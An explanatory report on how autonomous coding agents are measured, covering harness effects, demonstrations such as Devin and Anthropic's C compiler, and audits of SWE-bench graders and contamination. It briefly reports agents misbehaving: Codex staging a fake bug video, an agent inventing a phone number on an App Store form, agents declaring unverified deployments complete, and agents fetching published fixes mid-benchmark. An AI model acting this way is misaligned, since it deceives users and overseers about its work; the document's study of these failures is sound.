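# How to measure autonomous coding and engineering agents

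## What an engineering agent does and what can be measured

An autonomous coding agent is an AI model that works through a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, an editor and a test runner. It reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. When it stops, it submits its changes for acceptance. Some companies have a person review every change before it takes effect, while others accept some changes without human review.

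People measure these agents by scores on sets of prepared tasks, edits accepted per week, hours from request to release, minutes people spend reading the agent's work, and faults that turn up later. These numbers often seem to contradict one another, usually because they come from different points between a request and running software.

"Engineering" here means mainly software engineering, because most of the evidence is about software. Software work is also unusually easy to measure, since a computer can easily run a program's tests and report whether they pass. There is some evidence on related work. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, including agents that tune performance, carry security fixes back to older versions and handle incidents in running systems. *From Question Answering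 to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks for general command-line work and for machine-learning engineering, with tasks like those in Kaggle data-science competitions.

### From a task to running software

Stripe's *Minions*, a post on the payment company's engineering blog, describes a typical task. An engineer tags an app in a Slack conversation, and the agent receives the whole thread and any links in it. The agent works on an isolated machine, which is ready in about ten seconds with Stripe's code already loaded. The machine has no connection to the internet or to production systems, so the agent can run commands without asking a person for permission.

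On that machine, model-driven work alternates with scripted steps such as version-control operations and linters (programs that flag style errors and simple mistakes). The scripted steps run whether or not the model calls them. Each time the agent pushes code, a selection of linters finishes in under five seconds. Slower automated checks (builds, tests and scanners) follow. Stripe runs a selection of its more than three million tests. If a test fails and has no automatic fix, the failure goes back to the agent, which may push a second time. Stripe doesn't allow a third round because it found that further rounds bring diminishing returns for the time and computing they use.

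An engineering agent produces a change, which is one proposed edit to a codebase, submitted for acceptance. Most developers call it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The engineer who assigned the task checks the change and asks a colleague to review it. If the colleague approves, the change can be merged into the main version of the code. Stripe first reported merging over 1,000 changes a week that were written entirely by agents, and later reported over 1,300. People reviewed every change.

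At Meta, some code changes can merge without a person reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that puts most AI-written changes through a sequence of gates. Fixed rules first exclude some changes, such as those to code that falls under financial-reporting law. A machine-learned score then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Finally, a language model reviews the change and must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no sign of risk. If a change fails any gate, it goes to a human reviewer. Otherwise it merges after a delay during which a person can still reject it. When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, including some written by people.

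After a change is merged, a person or program still has to release the new version, and a report that this has happened can be wrong. *Loop Engineering* (2026), an account of coordinating agents in production, includes "self-attested completion" among the recurring failures it describes. In this failure, an agent sends a deployment request, receives a reply that the server has accepted it, and declares the task complete. The reply does not establish that the new version is handling any traffic. Once the new version does run, faults that every check missed can appear. These are called escaped failures, and they may show up as reverts (removals of merged changes), incidents, or later repairs.

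### Model, harness and reviewers

Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that coding agents are "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems". The part of that system closest to the model is the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and limits. Guo and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its harness, and they divide the harness by function: what the model can observe, what stays in its working context, how the loop of steps runs and stops, which actions are available, what the system stores, and how it verifies and restrains the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model working together.

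Some studies have found that the harness has large effects, but how much it matters is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repair tasks in real codebases, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model fixed and changed only how the harness handled a context that was filling up. The agent completely solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the full conversation, and 72 when it shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent stalled. That experiment allowed the model a window of only 20,480 tokens (units of text, most of them shorter than a word), and managing the context matters a great deal in a window that small.

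The most careful test so far, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), gives less reason to think that the choice of harness matters. Nearly all earlier comparisons had run each pairing of model and harness only once, although ten repeats of a single unchanged setup had already differed by up to 6 percentage points. Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses and repeated the runs unchanged as a control. No harness led consistently. Where the data could put a limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the unchanged setup. But OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and beat one of them by 14 points with another.

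Cost varied more. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points over 50 tasks, while the number of tokens per solved task differed about fortyfold. Changing the harness may well multiply the cost with little effect on the score, and a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

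Other parts of the setup can change what a score means. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. Model updates can also affect results. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees reported that a provider's update had changed their agent's behaviour when they had not changed any of their own code, prompts or tools. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of versions and settings on a particular date.

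Whether an agent's change is merged depends on the reviewers and the project as well as the agent. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read through 717 agent-written changes to popular open-source projects to find out why maintainers had accepted or rejected them. Of the 353 rejections, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, 31.2% had causes in the workflow, such as a duplicate or a change that a newer one had superseded, and 33.1% had no visible reason. In 15.4% of the 364 merges, a reviewer had prompted revisions or committed corrections directly. That share was 59% for GitHub Copilot but only one merge in 167 for OpenAI Codex. Peralta and colleagues link part of this gap to the practices of the projects in which each agent worked, so a ranking of agents by merge rate would partly reflect differences between projects.

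### Points of measurement along the path

Each family of measures takes its reading at a particular place.

| Measure | Point on the path | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | End of the agent's run on a prepared task, where a grader (usually hidden tests) marks the result right or wrong | Review, merge, release and operation |
| Consistency | The same point, over repeated runs of the same task | The same later stages |
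| Time horizon | The same point, with tasks ordered by how long a human expert needs | The same later stages |
| Throughput | A chosen finishing line, often the merge, counted per day or week | Tasks that never got there, and faults that appear afterwards |
| Cycle time | The interval between a chosen start and a chosen end | How much of the interval was human work |
| Review effort | From submission to the decision to merge or reject | Faults that the reviewers missed |
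| Escaped failures | After the merge, for a fixed number of days | Changes that nobody merged, and slower faults |

The word "chosen" in the table matters because studies measure time between different events. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology startup, measures lead time from the opening of a pull request to its merge. It warns that an open pull request is not always ready for review, so the wait for a first approval can include time when the work was still going on. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) measures turnaround from creation to closure, so it includes rejected changes. Meta measures "time to close" from when the author publishes the diff. None of these intervals includes the time between when a task is assigned and when a change appears, which is when the agent does most of its work.

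Review effort is also easy to mismeasure, because more than one person spends time on a change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google of about 60 minutes of active work per change between sending it for review and submitting it. This is the time the change's author spends getting it through review, and it doesn't include the reviewer's reading time. When an agent is the author, it is not obvious who does that work.

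### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. Over four weeks, a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks. The agent proposes 900 changes and gives up on the other 100 tasks. Of the 900 changes, 720 pass the automated checks, and an engineer spends 30 minutes reviewing each of those. The engineers merge 540 of them. Within 30 days of merging, 27 of the 540 are reverted or cause an incident.

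| Stage | Number | Share of the 1,000 tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks assigned | 1,000 | 100% | |
| Changes proposed | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Changes that pass the checks and go to review | 720 | 72% | 80% |
| Changes merged | 540 | 54% | 75% |
| Merged changes with no revert or incident in 30 days | 513 | 51.3% | 95% |

The same agent's success rate in the same month can be reported as 90%, 72%, 54% or 51.3%. All four figures are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The 90% figure measures how often the agent produced something to look at. A manager deciding whether to hand over the next thousand tasks of the same kind needs a figure nearer the bottom of the table.

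The merge rate also depends on the denominator. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* defines it as merged pull requests divided by closed ones, leaving out those still open. If the company has closed all 900 proposals, its merge rate by that definition is 540 out of 900, or 60%, and the 100 tasks that the agent gave up on are not counted. A company that opens a pull request only after the checks pass would report 540 out of 720, or 75%, for the same work.

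The reviews take 360 hours, a little more than the full-time work of two engineers over the four weeks. A quarter of those hours go to changes that never merge. Counting all 180 refused changes as agent errors would be a mistake, given what Peralta and colleagues found about rejections.

The 27 failures are 5% of the merged changes. For comparison with real projects, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked 4,505 merged agent-written changes in popular open-source repositories for 30 days each. Within that time, 22.9% of the changes were followed by a fix that touched the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether the fix really repaired the earlier change, which reduced the share to 4.5%. Within the same repositories and period, the odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

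The 4.5% is close to the invented 5%, but it counts repairs, which are often milder than reverts or incidents. The method would also miss a fault that someone fixed in another file or after the thirtieth day. The agents in the data date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the figure is a reference point for the size of the problem but weak evidence about current agents.

Figures like this also arrive late. A change merged on the last day of the company's four weeks needs another 30 days of observation, so the 51.3% is not available until day 58, and the provider may have updated the model by then. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week, so an early reading is informative but too low.

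The company could merge more changes if its engineers reviewed less, but the 27 would probably grow. Neither throughput nor the failure rate alone shows this tradeoff. "Risk-bounded throughput" would, but the term has no standard published definition. Here it means the most changes per unit of time that an organisation can accept while the failure rate stays under a set limit with stated confidence. Meta's practice comes closest to this. Adams and colleagues report that Meta relaxed RADAR's risk threshold to let more changes through while it monitored reverts and production incidents.

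## Why a successful demonstration is weak evidence

The company in the invented example could publish a video of the agent producing any one of its 513 sound changes. The video would look the same if the agent had produced only five sound changes from the 1,000 tasks. A demonstration shows one finished piece of work and leaves out the other attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

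### How people make a demonstration

The presenter can choose a task that suits the agent. If the first attempt goes badly, the presenter can run the agent again and show the best result. Even if every presenter made only one attempt, people would share successes more often than failures, so the audience would still see an unrepresentative sample.

People also help in ways that the audience can't see. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recorded the help they gave in their own demonstration, in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. The researchers spent about eight hours on setup and did two rehearsals before the main run, then stepped in five times during it. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. The fifth came when the agent could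 not find login details that it already had.

A recording can also mislead if the agent made it in an artificial environment. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer danluu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the commit (a saved set of edits) that had introduced a bug and prove it with a video. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. When danluu tried the same steps by hand, the bug did not appear. Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment.

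Finally, a demonstration usually ends before escaped failures can appear. Apple approved the breathing app even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had made up a phone number on the review form. Kapoor and colleagues found the made-up number only by reading the agent's logs.

### The arithmetic of a single success

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a presenter who runs the agent ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. For ten attempts, it is 65% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 40% for one that succeeds 5% of the time.

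A success is informative only if a poor agent would have been unlikely to produce it. If the presenter announces a single attempt in advance, an agent with a 90% success rate is three times as likely to pass as one with a 30% rate. If the presenter shows the best of ten attempts, the two agents' chances of producing at least one success are nearly 100% and 97%, so the audience learns almost nothing about which agent it is watching.

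A single attempt without any selection is better evidence, but it still leaves a wide range of possible success rates. If we start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, a success makes each rate more believable in proportion to its size. The probability that the true rate is below x is then x². This gives a 5% chance that the true rate is below about 22%, a 25% chance that it is below 50%, and only a 19% chance that it is above 90%.

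An agent with success rate p has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, compared with p in a single attempt. This probability is nearly the same for all but the lowest values of p, so seeing a success picked from ten attempts barely changes the initial estimate of the agent's success rate.

| Evidence | 5th percentile of the true rate | Median |
|---|---|---|
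| None (uniform prior) | 5% | 50% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 11% | 55% |
| One success in one attempt | 22% | 71% |

The 22% figure depends on the prior. A standard confidence bound, which uses no prior, rules out only success rates below 5% after one success. Both calculations assume that future tasks resemble the demonstrated one, which isn't true if the presenter chose an easy task.

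### Devin, 2024

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an early coding agent. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) presented examples of Devin building and deploying a website, fixing a bug in an open-source library, and doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Wu did not state how many attempts the examples took or how Cognition chose them.

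According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the software developer Carl Brown argued in April 2024 that Devin had not completed the advertised job in the Upwork example and had spent time fixing errors in its own code. The person who had posted the job then released a video supporting Brown.

Wu's announcement also included a measured success rate. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. That was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six issues out of seven.

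Outsiders could test Devin more widely once it went on general sale in December 2024. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks, costing $212 in total, on a chat application at the company Liquid AI. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest and partly succeeded at another. A team at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks over a month and published the whole list in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The team counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would complete. One person spent several hours on Devin's failed attempts at a feature before giving up and writing it without Devin in about 90 minutes.

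Answer.AI's first two tasks both succeeded. If the team had stopped there and applied the uniform prior, it would have estimated a 95% probability that the success rate was above 37%. After all 20 tasks, the same method gives a range of about 7% to 33%. Part of the difference is luck, but the early tasks were also small programs written from scratch, while much of the later work involved unfamiliar codebases.

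These trials are too old to show what current agents can do, but they allow a comparison between two kinds of evidence in one announcement. The benchmark rate of 13.86% was close to the 15% that Answer.AI found and the 10% at Liquid AI, while readers could not have predicted either rate from the examples. The match is partly a coincidence, because the tasks were different and Cognition had had nine months to improve the product.

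### Cursor's browser, January 2026

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents build a web browser. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run without human intervention. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that the post had over 6 million views.

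Lin disclosed that the successful run came after a series of failed designs. In one, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. But Lin's post did not include instructions for building the browser or identify a version that worked.

Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the 100 most recent commits compiled cleanly.

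The browser did run, however. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes Lin loading Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub a week later, and reports that the pages were usable, if a little slow. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, was off because an agent had disabled its unfinished engine. Lin said the system allowed broken commits because requiring every commit to compile would have held up the other agents, and later commits soon fixed the small errors. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits take a few minutes, so embedding-shapes' check was accurate but may have covered only a short period. Cursor could have prevented the confusion by naming one commit that compiled.

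The claim "without human intervention" was true of the run itself, since Lin's system offered no way to steer the agents once they had started. But before it began, people had put the official web standards into the project and given the agents reference images to compare with their own screenshots. The agents also brought in an existing library, Taffy, to handle two of the main methods of page layout, and Lin told Willison that they perhaps should have written that part themselves.

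The cost is unclear. Lin mentioned "trillions of tokens" but gave no price. Kapoor and colleagues list the project at about 3 billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000. Those figures are probably too low, because a status display in Willison's article shows a single group of agents using about 13 billion tokens in 46 hours.

The amount of code is not a good guide to the achievement either. Willison (2026) described a basic browser renderer that one engineer built with one agent in three days, using 20,000 lines of code.

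### Anthropic's C compiler, February 2026

Anthropic disclosed much more about its demonstration. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

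The agents had no internet access and worked without active supervision, but Carlini put a great deal of work into their environment, finding test suites, writing build scripts and adding new tests as the agents made new kinds of mistakes. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build, Carlini wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, a long-established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. Few software projects have a finished, trusted equivalent like GCC to compare against. The $20,000 also doesn't include Carlini's time.

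Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration video used GCC's.

Because Anthropic published the code, outsiders soon found more problems. Within hours, according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a user reported that the "Hello world" program in the project's own instructions would not compile on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux. The compiler was looking for standard files in the wrong places, a fault that may not appear on a developer's own machine. *CCC vs GCC* also describes its own attempt to build the Linux kernel. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the final linking step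 failed, in the area where Carlini had warned of problems.

The same author used the compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database. The compiled database gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes on a benchmark that a GCC build without optimisation finished in 10.3 seconds. The headline ratio of 737 comes mostly from one of the 42 database operations, which accounted for about 98% of the time. The others together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC.

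John Regehr, whose research group builds tools that test compilers on random C programs, asked whether the compiler worked correctly on programs its makers had not chosen. Regehr (2026) cites an early test in which the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. The agents had spent two weeks working to pass the test suites, so the compiler's 99% pass rate on those suites was a poor guide to how it would perform on new programs.

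Regehr then had a different agent, Codex, fix each bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new random programs from each tool produced no further errors. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its original tests that nobody could repair it, and this result counts against that. However, the testing covered only the parts of C that the two tools generate, and Regehr still judged the compiler far below production standard.

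*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports on an agent-built compiler that at first produced wrong code for 6 of 100 random programs. All six passed after repairs, but the retest used the same 100 programs, so it confirms the repairs but doesn't show how often the compiler would fail on new ones.

### What a demonstration can establish

One success proves that a result is possible with a particular model, harness and budget. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is often what people need to know. Governments and companies preparing for new capabilities want early warning of the best that agents can do, and repeating a $20,000 experiment hundreds of times is too expensive. Carlini likewise wanted to find what models could "just barely achieve" so that people could prepare for what later models would do reliably.

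In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) describes a personal experiment in having Claude write a browser. By November 2026, after seven weeks, Rašić could show it displaying a post on X, a site that depends on JavaScript. Anyone who dismissed Cursor's browser in January because it was slow and incomplete would have missed where the technology was heading, though relying on it to plan a product that month would have been a worse mistake.

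A failed demonstration does not prove that agents cannot do the task. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 could not produce a compiler that handled large real programs, but its successor could.

Five disclosures would make a demonstration better evidence of how often an agent succeeds. The three cases differ widely in how many they provide.

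| Disclosure | Devin launch examples | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | No figure | Some failed designs described, no count of runs | Results with earlier models, no count of runs with Opus 4.6 |
| How the presenter picked the task | No explanation | Ambitious, well specified and easy to check by eye | The same project for every Claude 4 model |
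| Human help | No account | Preparation described later, in an interview | Tests, scripts and the GCC comparison described |
| Cost | No figure | Tokens only | Just under $20,000, without Carlini's time |
| Code | None with the announcement | Public, but with no working version marked | Public, with its full history |

The number of attempts matters most for estimating a success rate, but none of the three presenters gave it. It should include abandoned runs and rehearsals, and so should the reported cost. Choosing the tasks before seeing any results, or drawing them at random as Cognition did for its benchmark figure, prevents the presenter from keeping only the tasks that went well. A log of human help should give the reason for each intervention, because classifying interventions involves judgement. Kapoor and colleagues counted the harness crash as an infrastructure problem, but a customer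 would still have had to restart the agent. They also recommend publishing the agent's full logs and stating beforehand what a success would show. Almost every earlier demonstration they surveyed lacked at least one such basic element.

Publishing the code lets other people judge the product even when they can't judge the agent. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes an especially strong case, in which agents took six weeks to port CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, to the proof language Lean. The new version also has a proof, which a computer can check, so the compiler would be no less correct if the agents had failed 50 times first. But a company planning a similar port would need to know about those failures.

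## What benchmark scores count, and what maintainers would accept

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of a demonstration, because its makers choose the tasks before anyone runs the agent, and the score includes the failures. The meaning of the score depends on the grader, which on most coding benchmarks is a set of automated tests. Code can pass those tests even if a project's maintainers would refuse to merge it.

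### How SWE-bench marks an attempt

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, set the pattern for benchmarks of this kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the marking. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The benchmark pairs the issue with the pull request that resolved it, and takes its tests from there. An attempt has four steps:

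1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix.
2. The agent explores the code, edits it and submits a change. It never sees the tests that will mark its work.
3. The grader applies the change and runs two sets of tests. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass once the code resolves the issue. The "Pass-to-Pass" tests already pass on the original code and must keep passing, which shows that the change has not broken something else.
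4. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. A single failing test makes the whole attempt a failure.

The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. There is no partial credit, and nobody reads the code.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. This subset is called SWE-bench Verified, and for about two years AI companies quoted their scores on it in most announcements of new models.

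Whoever runs the benchmark still has decisions to make. The research group Epoch AI runs it independently and lists its choices in *SWE-bench Verified*. It leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. It blocks network access and deletes the repository's history after the issue, which contains the human fix. It also tells the agent not to modify the tests. An agent that renamed a function and updated the tests to match might have written sound code, but the original tests would still use the old name and fail. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised its token limits, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

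### How grader errors change a score

A grader can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject correct work, and it can accept wrong work. Let s be the agent's true success rate, b the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong work that it accepts. Correct work that passes makes up s(1 − b) of all attempts, and wrong work that passes makes up (1 − s)a. The score is the sum of the two:

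observed = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Suppose an agent truly solves 60% of the tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. That is close to the truth, but only because the errors nearly cancel. Fourteen attempts in every hundred have the wrong mark. Other invented values show what happens when they don't cancel:

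| True success rate (s) | Correct work rejected (b) | Wrong work accepted (a) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 69% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 23.5% |
| 95% | 10% | 20% | 86.5% |

The same grader gives a weak agent a score nearly five times its true success rate, and a strong agent a score more than eight points below its true rate. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true lead of 10 points, 70% to 60%, appears as 7 points. And an agent whose wrong answers happen to be the kind the tests miss can score 70% with a true rate of 60%, ahead of a better agent.

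If a is the share of incorrect solutions that the grader passes and b is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, the true success rate is s = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b). In practice, people have to estimate a and b by having experts check a sample of the grader's decisions. The estimates depend on what the experts count as correct. If "correct" means that the code does what the issue asked, a may be small. If it means that a maintainer would merge the code, a will be larger, because the tests don't measure style or readability.

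### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue never specified. For example, one task was to make a code-analysis tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. One such task came from a pull request that fixed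 three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the hardest quarter or so of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on maintainers having merged every fix in the set. But a merge shows that one fix was good, not that the tests would accept a different good fix.

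If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best model's 80.9%. These flaws therefore make scores too low as a measure of what agents can do. The audit was much less suited to finding the opposite flaw, tests that are too weak, because tasks with such tests would mostly be among those that o3 solved, and OpenAI's reviewers didn't look at those.

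OpenAI also found signs that models had trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced it.

To look for this more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Gemini recited one task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check the conversations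 for leaks.

This kind of exposure is different from a grader error. The grader correctly accepts the remembered fix, but the agent would not do as well on an issue that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure adds to a score, but it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but its makers built it in much the same way, from the history of real repositories. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which led the company to stop recommending the benchmark.

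An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then checked these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, running tests and studying how attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30%.

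As in SWE-bench Verified, some of these tasks had tests that were too strict or prompts that left out things the tests required. Some prompts pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete change could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agent-led review in 4.1%. The benchmark therefore had some errors that lowered scores and others that raised them, and nobody can tell from the score alone which had the larger effect.

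The top score can't be taken at face value. A score of 80.3% means the best agent passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the agent must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Weak tests can explain only some of these passes, because they were the main problem in about 30 tasks by one count and 69 by the other. In the remaining cases, the agent must have met requirements that the prompt left out or contradicted. It may have worked them out from the surrounding code, guessed, or remembered the original change. OpenAI had earlier found some signs of exposure to SWE-bench Pro's answers, though fewer and milder ones than for SWE-bench Verified.

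Flaws like these cannot explain all of the 57-point rise in eight months. Even if the best agent passed all 249 tasks that the engineers found broken, it must also have passed 338 of the other 482. The earlier score of 23.3% corresponds to only 170 passes in total.

### What maintainers would merge

The two audits checked whether the tests were fair to the agent. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the tests were strict enough. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI and said whether they would merge each one or ask for revisions.

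The changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 of the 500 tasks. METR put the changes on GitHub in private copies of the repositories, restored to their historical state, and did not tell the maintainers which ones AI had written. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted the rest as rejections.

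Reviewers are inconsistent, and some would refuse almost anything. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, which holds the AI changes to the same standard as the human ones, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest.

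METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes were rejected for code quality, such as verbose code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the project, or didn't fix the issue even though every test passed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests but didn't work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

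METR also tried a more lenient standard, to check whether the gap was just fussiness about style. It counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores still fell by about half.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the two grader errors. METR had the maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one. If an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 30 of the 60 passes and about 1.5 of the 40 failures, its true rate by the maintainers' standard is about 31.5%. In this example, the tests reject about 5% of the work that maintainers would accept and pass about 44% of the work they would refuse.

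The 5% looks too low beside OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks. METR did not choose its 27 issues at random, and a sample that small is compatible with as many as 19% of failed attempts having been wrongly rejected. OpenAI examined only tasks that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

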